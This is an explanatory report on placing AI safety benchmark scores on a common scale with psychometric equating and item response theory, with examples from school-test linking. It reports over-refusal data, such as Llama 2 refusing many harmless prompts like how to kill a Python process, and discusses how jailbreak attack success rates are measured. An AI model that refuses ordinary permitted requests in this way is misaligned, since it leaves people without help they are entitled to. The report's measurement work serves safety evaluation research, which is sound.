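# Putting AI safety benchmarks on a common scale with test equating

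## Why can scores from two safety benchmarks not be compared directly?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring each of a language model's responses. Researchers combine the scores and publish the result, often as a percentage. Suppose one model refused 92% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and a second model refused 80% in another. The second model could still be as safe as the first, or safer, because its benchmark may have contained harder requests, given it more chances to fail, or applied a stricter scoring rule. When two groups of pupils sit different examination papers, testing organisations deal with the same problem by equating, which means adjusting scores statistically so that a given score stands for the same performance on either paper. Whether equating could work for safety benchmarks depends first on what goes into their scores.

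In this report, an item is one scored prompt, and a judge is whatever does the scoring, whether a list of keywords, a classifier, a language model or a person.

### What the headline numbers count

The most familiar safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories that range from harassment to unqualified legal advice. Its main metric is the fulfillment rate, the share of responses with substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, so a lower rate means more refusal. A response that apologizes and then helps counts as fulfillment, and one that agrees but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal. Among the 56 models tested, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than 10% of the instructions, while eight models fulfilled more than half.

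Over-refusal, the opposite fault, is when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that use alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They added 200 unsafe contrasts, since a model that answers everything would otherwise look perfect. The main score is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses, with full and partial refusals reported separately. Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's text), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%. Three authors labelled the responses by hand. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses the same prompts but has GPT-4o label each response as either refusal or compliance. This leaves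 no category for partial refusals, which made up more than a third of Llama 2's refusals of safe prompts in *XSTest*.

In toxicity tests, the model receives no request. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentence beginnings from web text and had each model continue each one 25 times. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. One main measure is the expected maximum toxicity, the highest of each prompt's 25 scores averaged over the prompts. The other is the probability that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. On prompts that were not themselves toxic, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a probability of 0.50.

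A maximum can only grow as the number of draws grows, so drawing 25 continuations is part of the definition of the score. Later users have nevertheless changed the number, and readers cannot tell this from the metric's name. The HELM Classic leaderboard, run by a Stanford research centre, draws 5 continuations per prompt, and Stanford AIMS Lab warns on its *RealToxicityPrompts* page that the page's figures and the original ones are "not directly comparable". *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, keeps the name "expected maximum toxicity" but draws 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens (word fragments), whereas Gehman and colleagues stopped at 20 tokens.

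The fourth kind of benchmark grades how harmful an answer is, on the view that a model may fail to refuse and still say nothing useful to a wrongdoer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) gives a language model a rubric with three questions. Did the response refuse (r, either 0 or 1)? How convincing was it (c, from 1 to 5)? How specific was it (s, from 1 to 5)? The score for the response is then

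S = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

and runs from 0 to 1. An answer with c = 4 and s = 3 scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is as vague and unconvincing as the rubric allows. Some studies work with this score as it stands, among them *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) turns it into a failure count instead. A prompt counts as a failure there if any one of several sampled responses scores above 0, with 0.5 as a second, more severe threshold. An answer with c = 2 and s = 2 scores 0.25, so it is a failure by the first threshold and acceptable by the second.

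Refusing more prompts can improve a model's score on one benchmark and worsen it on another. A model that refused every prompt would get the best possible score on SORRY-Bench, 0%, and the worst possible score on the safe half of XSTest, 100%.

### How fragmented the field is

These four benchmarks are a small part of what exists. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 papers that introduce a safety benchmark, drawn from preprints and the main machine learning, language processing and fairness venues. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a proportion of binary outcomes, such as safe or unsafe, biased or unbiased. Most of the benchmarks therefore report the same kind of number, but they share little else. Only 79 of the 210 (38%) tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.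 In the others, the benchmark's makers largely decide what counts as unsafe. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades they use.

Yu and colleagues contrast safety scores with temperature. Two thermometers agree because physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, anchor the scale. Safety scores have no such points. In their example, a drop in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily mean that users encounter half as much harm. They also show that similar refusal rates can correspond to very different risks. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. After weighting by how often each kind of request appears in a log of real conversations, they estimate that the model would let through about seven times as much hateful or toxic material as self-harm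 material per query.

The review also found that most benchmarks leave out the same things. About 81% test only risks that their makers had defined in advance, and 68% use only single exchanges, never a longer conversation. This helps linking a little, because two benchmarks made of single prompts are at least the same kind of test. The exact counts deserve some caution, because the reviewers coded by hand, stopped adding benchmarks once new ones showed no new patterns, and describe the figures as indicative trends. A different sample could move the 38% by several points without changing the overall pattern.

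Researchers who study attacks on models had met this problem earlier. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour that a judge counts as successful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, looked at ten earlier papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different evaluation setups, which they called "essentially incomparable across papers". The number of tokens a model may generate before the judge looks at the output, which nobody had standardised, could change the success rate by up to 30%. They therefore proposed a common benchmark with the length fixed at 512 tokens. This helps people compare results when they all use HarmBench, but not when they have a HarmBench result for one model and a SORRY-Bench result for another.

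### The conditions for comparing attack success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two attack success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. The paper draws an analogy with clinical trials, where statisticians use the survival rate among the trial's patients to estimate what they want to know, the survival rate in the wider population. They call this target quantity the estimand. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and its estimand is the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds against the system. Comparing two rates makes sense if their estimands can be meaningfully compared, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

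Defining the estimand requires a criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a distribution of harmful goals from which the prompts come, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. In practice, the judge approximates the criterion and a finite list of prompts approximates the distribution. The definition also needs an aggregation rule for combining several attempts at the same prompt into one success or failure. Papers often leave this rule vague, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the results depend on it.

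The main example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison of two attack methods on one model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The lower rate was based on a single response to each prompt. For the higher one, the researchers drew 392 responses to each prompt, and the judge evaluated only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K responses is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one response and 98% for 392. A method with almost no effect per attempt can therefore score close to 100%, and the two published rates don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. When they reran part of the experiment, the success rate for single responses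 stayed near 20% under nearly all sampling settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings made the output more varied.

The second condition can fail even when the attempts match. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from another large study. They judged that complying would clearly breach OpenAI's policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers those two has done nothing wrong, but its success rate still goes up. Judges also make errors, and if the errors differ between systems, two systems with the same true rate of 50% can score 60% and 46%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found similar effects within one set of 50 requests. Changing the judge or the number of attempts allowed reversed the order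 of some methods, although they did not establish that the differences were statistically significant.

Although the argument concerns attacks, the paper extends it to other evaluations of generative AI, and it fits ordinary safety benchmarks closely. Two benchmarks nearly always draw their prompts from different distributions, because their makers chose different topics and styles. Strictly speaking, their scores therefore estimate different quantities. A statistical adjustment may still be able to make the scores comparable if one benchmark asks about the same sort of thing as the other but with harder prompts, though not if the benchmarks are about different things. Telling these cases apart requires results for individual prompts, because an overall percentage combines the difficulty of the prompts with the safety of the model.

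### Items, traits and the two-parameter curve

Such data fits naturally in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, calls this table the response matrix. With N models and M items, the entry Y_ij is model i's result on item j. It may be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a number between 0 and 1, or blank if the model was not given the item. For safety benchmarks, someone must decide what counts as a pass. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), an analysis of up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks, enters a 1 for whichever response the benchmark rewards. Refusing is thus generally a pass on a harmful request and a failure on a harmless one. This coding at least ensures that a higher entry is better in every column.

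Each row also needs a precise label. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it, so the two versions belong in separate rows even though they have the same weights.

If one group of models took the first benchmark and another group took the second, a matrix with the two benchmarks' columns side by side has two filled blocks and two empty ones. A model's raw score is the average of the filled part of its row, so comparing raw scores across the groups compares averages over different columns.

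Item response theory is a family of statistical models, developed for educational tests, that predicts each entry from one property of the test-taker and a few properties of the item. For binary entries a common choice is the two-parameter logistic model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a language model passes an item, and exp is the exponential function. The symbol θ (theta) is the model's trait, its position on a scale that the items are supposed to share. Many sources call it ability; for a safety benchmark it would be something like the tendency to respond safely. The two parameters that give the curve its name describe the item. The difficulty b is the trait level at which a model passes the item half the time, since the exponent is zero when θ = b. The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. A model one unit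 above an item's difficulty passes it 62% of the time if a = 0.5, 73% if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. The scale has no natural zero or unit, and analysts commonly set both so that the models in their data have an average θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The formula depends only on the difference θ − b. A low score can therefore come from a low θ or from items with a high b, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Item difficulty varies widely in safety benchmarks. Across the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested, the average fulfillment rate was only about 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, so nearly every model passes those items. Most of the same models readily gave legal advice, which the benchmark counts as a failure. A new benchmark with twice the share of legal questions would make all of them look less safe, even though none had changed. Wording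 matters too, since phrasing the instructions as questions lowered fulfillment by up to 13 percentage points for some models.

Graded scores such as those of StrongREJECT do not fit this curve directly. An analyst can either use a related model that accepts continuous data or choose a cut-off to separate passes from failures. The cut-off affects the difficulty, because the same prompt is easier to pass if failure begins at 0.5 than if it begins just above 0.

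### A worked reversal

In this example, every item in two benchmarks has a = 1. All items have b = −1 in the easy benchmark and b = 1 in the hard one. Model A has θ = 0.5. On the easy items θ − b is 1.5, so its pass rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. On the hard items θ − b is −0.5, so its pass rate is 38%. Model B is less safe, with θ = −0.5.

| | Easy benchmark (b = −1) | Hard benchmark (b = 1) |
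|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0.5) | 82% | 38% |
| Model B (θ = −0.5) | 62% | 18% |

Each benchmark ranks the two models correctly, and by the same margin, when both models take it. But if the developer of model A publishes its 38% on the hard benchmark and the developer of model B publishes its 62% on the easy one, the less safe model, B, appears to lead by 24 points. This can happen even when both developers report honestly and neither benchmark is flawed. Adding more prompts would not help, because the reversal comes from the difference in difficulty rather than from chance.

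Adding a fixed number of points to every score on the hard benchmark does not make it comparable with a score on the easy one. Models A and B both lose 44 points in going from the easy benchmark to the hard one, but their losses are equal only because the models sit at equal distances on either side of the midpoint between the benchmarks. A third model with θ = 2 would score 95% on the easy items and 73% on the hard ones, a loss of 22 points, so adding 44 points to its hard score would give 117%. The curve flattens towards both ends, so any rule that converts one score into the other must be nonlinear. For the same reason, the same difference in θ can produce different gaps in percentage points. Models A and B are one unit apart and differ by 20 points on either of these benchmarks, but on a set of items with b = 3 they would score about 8% and 3%.

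If the difficulties are known on a common scale, solving the equation for θ resolves the puzzle. A score of 38% on the hard benchmark gives θ = 0.5 and a score of 62% on the easy one gives θ = −0.5, so model A is ahead again. But this calculation assumes that the same θ applies to both sets of items, which cannot hold in general for SORRY-Bench and the safe half of XSTest. A model that refuses everything passes every item on SORRY-Bench and fails every safe prompt on XSTest, while a model that answers everything does the reverse. If a is positive for all the items, the model that refuses everything must have the higher θ to explain the SORRY-Bench results and the lower θ to explain the XSTest results.

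## What does equating mean in educational testing, and what does it require?

Testing organisations seldom use one set of questions for long, because candidates would share them with later candidates. They write a new version, called a form, to the same plan, but it is usually a little easier or harder than the last one. Equating adjusts scores to remove this unintended difference, so that scores from either form can be used interchangeably. People often want to compare tests built to different plans too. Psychometricians, the statisticians who work on tests, have other procedures for this, but they don't make the scores fully interchangeable.

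### Four kinds of linking

Linking is any procedure that relates scores on one test to scores on another. Robert Mislevy in 1992 and Robert Linn in 1993 classified these procedures by the conclusions their results can support, and Paul Holland and Neil Dorans proposed another framework in 2006. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, builds on their work and treats equating as the strictest kind of linking.

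A concordance is a table that matches scores on two tests with similar but not identical content. The tests should also be alike in length, reliability and use. The matched scores hold the same position in the group that supplied the data, but they do not measure the same thing, and another group could produce a different table.

Vertical scaling puts tests of the same subject but different difficulty, such as mathematics tests for successive school grades, on a single scale to show growth. Moses explains that such scales can be unstable because the measured growth depends on which grade's content the test contains. For example, if schools teach division in grades 3 and 4, pupils gain a lot on division questions in those years and less afterwards. Linking an easy safety benchmark to a harder successor on the same topics would require vertical scaling.

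Prediction requires the least. A university can estimate a student's grades from an admission test even though grades and test scores measure different things. It needs only a group of people with both results, and the estimate is most trustworthy for people like them.

The US National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) describes a still weaker procedure called moderation, in which the analyst matches the score distributions of different tests taken by different groups. This supports only very general comparisons. Treating the top tenth of models on one safety leaderboard as equal to the top tenth on another would be an example of moderation, and the comparison would be wrong whenever the models on one leaderboard were safer overall.

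### Linear and equipercentile equating

Suppose five pupils take two papers, X and Y, each with a maximum of 20 marks. Real equating needs many more candidates, but five are enough to show the arithmetic. The last three columns show each pupil's X score converted to the Y scale, using a different method in each column.

| Pupil | Score on X | Score on Y | X converted, linear | X converted, equipercentile | Y predicted by regression |
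|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Cal | 8 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Dee | 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Eve | 12 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

The average is 8 on X and 14 on Y. Since the same pupils took both, Y is the easier paper. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 2.83 on X and 5.66 on Y. Linear equating gives the converted scores the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of Y:

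y = μ_Y + (σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

With these numbers, y = 14 + 2(x − 8). Dee's 10 becomes 18, but Eve's 12 becomes 22 on a paper that has only 20 marks. The scores on Y bunch towards the top, so a straight line doesn't fit them there.

Equipercentile equating matches scores by their position in the two distributions. The lowest score on X corresponds to the lowest on Y, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. In symbols, y = G⁻¹(F(x)), where F(x) is the share of the group scoring x or less on X and G is the same function for Y. A 6 on X therefore becomes 12 and a 12 becomes 20, both of which are possible scores on Y. The two methods give nearly the same results when the distributions have the same shape. With a small group, the percentiles vary irregularly from one score to the next, so analysts often smooth the distributions first.

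A researcher with both sets of scores might instead fit a regression line, which predicts Y from X with the smallest average squared error:

y = μ_Y + r(σ_Y / σ_X)(x − μ_X)

Here r, the correlation between the two scores, is 0.75, and the line is y = 14 + 1.5(x − 8). It predicts Y scores better than linear equating does, but it is not an equating function, because it pulls every prediction towards the average. The predicted scores have a standard deviation of 4.24, compared with 5.66 for the real Y scores. If an examination board used them as equated scores, weak candidates would gain by sitting X and strong ones would lose.

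Regressing in one direction and then the other also doesn't return the original score. The regression of Y on X predicts a 20 on Y from Eve's 12 on X, but the regression of X on Y predicts a 10.25 on X from a 20 on Y. Linear equating turns a 10 on X into an 18 on Y, and an 18 on Y back into a 10 on X. The regression line and the linear equating line are the same only when the correlation is perfect (r = 1).

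### Who takes which test

Comparing averages worked because the same pupils took both papers. When different groups take the two papers, a difference in scores may come from the papers or from the pupils, and the data collection has to be designed to separate the two. Here A stands for a set of anchor items that both groups answer.

| Design | First group takes | Second group takes | What separates difficulty from ability |
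|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | X and Y | no second group | The same people take both forms |
| Random groups | X | Y | Random assignment makes the groups alike |
| Non-equivalent groups with an anchor test | X and A | Y and A | Performance on A shows how the groups differ |

A single group gives precise results from few people and is the only one of these designs that directly shows how closely the two tests correlate. But pupils tire, or learn something from the first test that helps with the second. Testers can check for this by having half the group take the tests in the opposite order. Language models largely avoid the problem because they can answer each prompt in a fresh session. Random groups also avoid it, but need larger samples for the same precision.

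The anchor design suits groups that differ from the start, such as candidates in different years. Suppose the first group averages 12 on X and 5 on the anchor, while the second averages 12 on Y and 7 on the anchor. The second group is stronger but averages the same on its main paper, so Y must be harder. To find out by how much, an analyst can chain two linear conversions. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 on X and Y and 2 on the anchor. In the first group, 12 on X corresponds to 5 on the anchor because both are averages. In the second group, 5 on the anchor is one standard deviation below average, so it corresponds to 8 on Y. A score of 12 on X is therefore equivalent to 8 on Y.

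This calculation assumes that the relation between X and the anchor would be the same in the second group, which never took X. The anchor data can't confirm this assumption. The items in A must also represent the content of both forms, or they will measure the wrong difference between the groups.

### What makes a conversion an equating

The correlation r appears in the regression formula but not in either equating formula, so the equating formulas would convert scores just as easily if the two papers had nothing in common. Moses illustrates this with columns of independent random numbers, which an analyst could align perfectly without learning anything about one from the other. Whether a conversion counts as equating depends on conditions outside the formula, and Holland and Dorans list five.

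Both forms must measure the same construct, meaning the trait behind the scores. The National Research Council points out that a formula could link a reading test to a mathematics test, but nobody could say what a converted score meant. Two tests with the same name can have a milder version of this problem. If one mathematics test is mostly algebra and the other mostly geometry, a pupil who is better at algebra and takes the algebra test gets a converted score that is too high.

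The forms must also be equally reliable, which means that chance affects both sets of scores equally. A candidate who answers 60% of questions correctly in the long run and needs 70% to pass will pass a test of 10 equally difficult questions 38% of the time, but a test of 100 such questions only about 2.5% of the time. The National Research Council repeats the old advice that a weak candidate with a choice of forms should choose the less reliable one. Converting the scores doesn't help, because the score from the short test keeps its large margin of error on the new scale. Moses adds that reliability should be high as well as equal.

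Symmetry means that the conversion from X to Y must be the exact reverse of the conversion from Y to X. Regression doesn't meet this requirement, as Eve's scores showed. Without symmetry, a comparison between two candidates could depend on whose score the analyst chose to convert.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed the requirement of equity, meaning that at every level of ability, it should make no difference to candidates which form they take. Among people of the same ability, converted X scores must therefore have the same distribution as Y scores, not just the same average. The candidate with a 60% success rate has the same expected percentage on the short and long tests but very different chances of passing, so equity fails. A candidate can then gain an advantage by choosing the form, and a developer could do the same by choosing which benchmark to report.

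The last condition, population invariance, is that the conversion should be the same whichever group supplies the data. Suppose schools in one state teach the material in test A and schools in another do not. A link from A to B computed in the first state will underestimate how pupils in the second would do on B. The National Research Council notes that testing more pupils does not reduce this error, since it affects them all in the same direction. In a North Carolina study that linked the state's mathematics test to a national one, the researchers had to shift the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups.

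Moses lists a sixth requirement, that candidates take both forms under the same conditions, including instructions, timing and scoring. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of what pupils know, showed how much this can matter. After its organisers changed several details of how they measured reading in 1984, the 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Later studies found several very small effects, none of which could have caused the drop alone. System prompts and limits on response length are similar details in safety benchmarks.

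No pair of forms meets all these requirements perfectly. Moses calls them aspirational and reports that critics have found them vague, impractical or even impossible. They are still useful for working out which claims a given link can't support.

### A single scale for American school tests

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents argued that statistical links among existing tests could provide the same comparisons. Congress asked the National Research Council, an advisory body, whether commercial and state tests could share a scale with each other and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Putting existing AI safety benchmarks on a common scale raises much the same question.

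In its interim report, *Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests* (1998), the National Research Council concluded that it was "not feasible" to put the full array of tests on a single scale, or to report individual pupils' scores from all of them on the NAEP scale. This was because the tests differed in content, in the type and difficulty of their questions, and in the thinking they required. They also differed in when and how schools gave them, how markers scored them, and what the results were used for. The committee found that a smaller set would be easier to link only if the tests were very similar in several important respects.

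Earlier attempts supported this caution, although one largely worked. In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight commercial reading tests, which made up almost 90% of the reading tests states used. Under a $1 million contract, it tested about 200,000 pupils to set national norms and 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils to equate the tests. The links were close enough to make scores comparable. The relations between tests were similar for boys and girls but differed across racial groups. The results were also out of date when they appeared, mainly because the tests had changed. The National Research Council still called the study a model of how to develop a link, but noted that reading tests in the 1970s were more alike than achievement tests in the 1990s.

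Later links were less precise. When a researcher linked four states' mathematics tests to NAEP in the 1990s, the 95% confidence interval for a pupil's linked score was almost two standard deviations wide. Pupils with the same state score also had different expected NAEP scores depending on their school district and minority status.

A link between two tests can also become less accurate over time. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The committee attributed this to teaching having shifted towards the state tests, which had consequences attached, but not towards NAEP. A link computed before the shift would then predict NAEP scores that were too high. Training a language model on prompts like those in one benchmark but not another could have the same effect.

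The committee did not rule out every link. When Virginia changed from one commercial test to another in 1997, it linked the two in mathematics, reading and language and left out subjects whose content differed too much. In a sample of 596 pupils, scores on the two eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81. Predictions for the state as a whole were close, but individual districts varied a good deal, so the link was good enough for tracking the state average but much less useful for judging a single district.

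### The concordance between the SAT and the ACT

Most American colleges need to compare applicants who took the SAT with applicants who took the ACT, a rival admission test. In *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores*, Dorans (1999) decided whether each pair of scores should have a concordance table or only a prediction. The data came from 103,525 students who had taken both tests within 217 days, a single-group design in which nobody controlled which test students took first.

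Dorans compared the SAT and ACT first by content and then by correlation. The two mathematics tests each had 60 questions, mostly on overlapping topics, and their scores correlated at 0.89. The overall scores correlated at 0.92. Dorans made concordance tables for both pairs by the equipercentile method. The SAT verbal score correlated at only 0.83 with each of the ACT English and reading scores, which was too low for a concordance table under the rule he proposed, so he offered predictions instead. About 95% of ACT reading scores should fall within 7 points of the predicted score, on a test with a maximum score of 36. The sum of the ACT English and reading scores was close enough to the SAT verbal score for a concordance. For the ACT science reasoning test, which had no SAT counterpart, he offered only a prediction.

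When the SAT changed in 2016, the old tables for comparing SAT and ACT scores no longer applied. ACT (2018) and the College Board, which owns the SAT, published new ones based on nearly 600,000 students who finished school in 2017 and had taken both tests. In these tables, an ACT composite score of 30 corresponds to 1370 on the SAT. ACT states that the tables "do not equate scores" and that a matched score does not perfectly predict how a student would do on the other test.

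Differences in content still affect a concordance. Moses explains that mathematics made up half of the combined SAT score in earlier concordances but only a quarter of the ACT total. A group that is relatively strong in mathematics will therefore do better on the SAT than expected from its ACT scores, and separate tables for men and women do differ. A published table describes the average relationship for one mix of students and would change if the mix did.

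Students who take both tests are not typical either. Those in Dorans's sample averaged 23.2 on the ACT, against a national average of 21.0. The sample for the 2018 tables was statistically weighted to more closely resemble the populations that take each test. A concordance between two safety benchmarks would have a similar weakness if mainly well-known models had been tested on both.

Even so, the SAT and ACT tables are useful, although the committee rejected a common scale for school tests. The two admission tests have similar purposes and stakes, and their overall scores correlate closely. The tests' owners also worked together on one large dataset and made a modest claim about the result.

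### Which methods work with few candidates

When two forms meet the requirements, an analyst must still choose among dozens of equating methods. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 of them on data from 1,000 real examinations, each with at least 5,000 candidates. They split each examination into two forms that shared some anchor items. They used the full set of candidates to get an accurate conversion between the forms, then checked how closely each method could recover it from a small sample.

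They varied the sample size (50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 candidates per form), the share of anchor items (between 18% and 40% of a form) and the difference in ability between the two groups. The groups were either random or differed by about 0.4 standard deviations in the medium condition and 0.8 in the largest, which made 60 scenarios in all. The table gives the average error of the best method, as a percentage of the maximum mark, when anchor items made up a quarter of each form.

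| Candidates per form | Random groups | Medium difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.08% (odds-transform) | 2.55% (odds-transform) | 2.86% (Rasch) |
| 100 | 1.65% (odds-transform) | 2.07% (Rasch) | 2.47% (Rasch) |
| 500 | 0.87% (smoothed equipercentile) | 1.18% (generalised partial credit) | 1.73% (generalised partial credit) |
| 2,000 | 0.44% (smoothed equipercentile) | 0.81% (generalised partial credit) | 1.40% (generalised partial credit) |

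Simple methods did best in small samples. The Rasch model is a logistic item response model that gives every item the same discrimination, and Benton and Carroll used a version that also handles questions worth several marks. Odds-transform equating, which they invented for the study, uses a curve that matches zero with zero, full marks with full marks and the average on one form with the average on the other, so it cannot produce an impossible score like Eve's 22. The generalised partial credit model, which estimates a separate discrimination for each item, performed well with 500 or more candidates. With 50 or 100 candidates it sometimes gave very poor results, probably because the fitting procedure had not settled on a solution.

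The best few methods often differed by 0.1 percentage points or less, so a reasonable second choice adds little error, but a bad choice can add much more. One common type of unsmoothed equipercentile equating, with the shortest anchor and the largest difference between groups, had a median error of 8.1% with 50 candidates and still 6.5% with 2,000. It did not fully correct for the difference in ability, and adding candidates could not fix that. Leaving the scores unadjusted was worse still over the whole study, since 38 of the other methods beat it in all 60 scenarios.

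The rows for 50 and 100 candidates are the relevant ones for safety benchmarks, where the candidates are language models and each study described so far had fewer than 200 of them. An error of two or three points would be tolerable for many purposes. But Benton and Carroll made both forms from one examination, so the forms shared a subject, a marking scheme and a population of candidates. They say their advice on methods applies equally to weaker kinds of linking, which is reasonable for the calculation itself. The error figures, however, cover only the error that remains when two tests measure the same thing, and two safety benchmarks by different makers may measure different things.

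## How does item response theory put separate tests on one scale?

In the worked reversal, we could put the two models back in the right order because we knew the difficulties of all the items on one scale. In practice, the items' parameters have to be estimated from the responses of a panel of models, which is called calibration. If two research groups calibrate two benchmarks on different panels, the difficulties are on two different scales, and so are the models' traits. Converting one scale to the other takes only two numbers. Psychometricians have several methods for finding them, which differ mainly in how well they handle imprecise estimates and items that have changed.

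### A scale without a natural zero or unit

The two-parameter model uses traits and difficulties only in the expression a(θ − b). Suppose we multiply every θ and every b by a positive number A, add a number B to each, and divide every a by A. Then

(a / A)[(Aθ + B) − (Ab + B)] = a(θ − b)

and every predicted probability stays the same. For example, a model with θ = 1.5 has a 62% chance of passing an item with a = 1 and b = 1. With A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, the model's θ becomes 1.7, the item's b becomes 1.3 and its a becomes 1.25, but the chance is still 62%. No amount of data can show which set of numbers is correct. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, by a unit and a zero point.

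The usual convention sets a panel's average θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, which makes two panels look alike even when they differ. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) shows this effect by simulating two groups of 10,000 test-takers, the second more able on average, and calibrating the same 20 items separately in each. An item with a true difficulty of −2 had an estimated difficulty of −0.84 in the first group and −1.73 in the second, because each calibration measured difficulty from a different average. Similarly, if one research group used language models from 2023 and another used models from 2026, the average model would have θ = 0 in both calibrations, even if the later models were much safer.

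The Rasch model sets the discrimination a to 1 for every item, which fixes the unit of the scale and leaves only the zero point arbitrary. Linking then requires estimating only the shift B, which is one reason the model suits small panels.

### Finding the constants from anchor items

Let X be the test whose scores we want to convert and Y the test whose scale we want to keep. Each anchor item has one pair of parameters from the X calibration and another from the Y calibration. If the item has not changed, the two pairs should satisfy b_Y = Ab_X + B and a_Y = a_X / A, apart from estimation error.

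The mean/sigma method uses only the difficulties. It chooses the constants that give the anchors the same mean and standard deviation on both scales:

A = σ(b_Y) / σ(b_X)

B = μ(b_Y) − Aμ(b_X)

This is linear equating again, applied to the difficulties of items instead of the scores of pupils. Suppose three anchors have the following difficulties.

| Anchor | b on X | b on Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −0.3 |
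| Second | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1.3 |

The means are 0 on X and 0.5 on Y, and the standard deviations are 1 on X and 0.8 on Y, so A = 0.8 and B = 0.5. A model with θ = 1.5 on X therefore has θ = 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.7 on Y. The curves for Y's items then predict how often the model would pass each item, even though it never took Y.

The mean/mean method instead calculates A from the discriminations, as A = μ(a_X) / μ(a_Y), and uses the same formula for B. If the three anchors all have a = 1 on X and a = 1.25 on Y, A is again 0.8, so both methods give the same result.

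They rarely do with real estimates. *IRT Equating using mirt*, Briggs's tutorial for a statistical software package, compares the methods on simulated data. Two groups of 500 students take 20 items each, of which 10 are anchors. The first group has a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Since the second group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on its own scale, B estimates its mean on the first group's scale and A estimates its standard deviation on that scale. The last three methods in the table are discussed below.

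| Method | Estimated mean of second group | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Mean/mean | 0.582 | 0.713 |
| Mean/sigma | 0.449 | 0.513 |
| Stocking–Lord | 0.493 | 0.669 |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.498 | 0.712 |
| Concurrent calibration | 0.503 | 0.719 |

This is only one simulated dataset, and Briggs warns that estimates from so few anchors and students are noisy. One easy anchor had an estimated difficulty of −0.92 in the first group and −3.34 in the second. Values like −3.34 widened the spread of difficulties on the second group's scale, which made A too small and led to the poor result for mean/sigma.

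### Matching whole curves

An extreme difficulty estimate often affects predictions less than its size suggests. After we convert that easy anchor's second set of parameters with the Stocking–Lord constants, its difficulty is still −1.75, well below the −0.92 from the first group. But its discrimination is low, so its curve is nearly flat and a large shift in difficulty changes the predictions only slightly. The two sets of parameters predict success rates of 66% and 72% for a student of average ability, and 80% and 81% for a student one unit above average.

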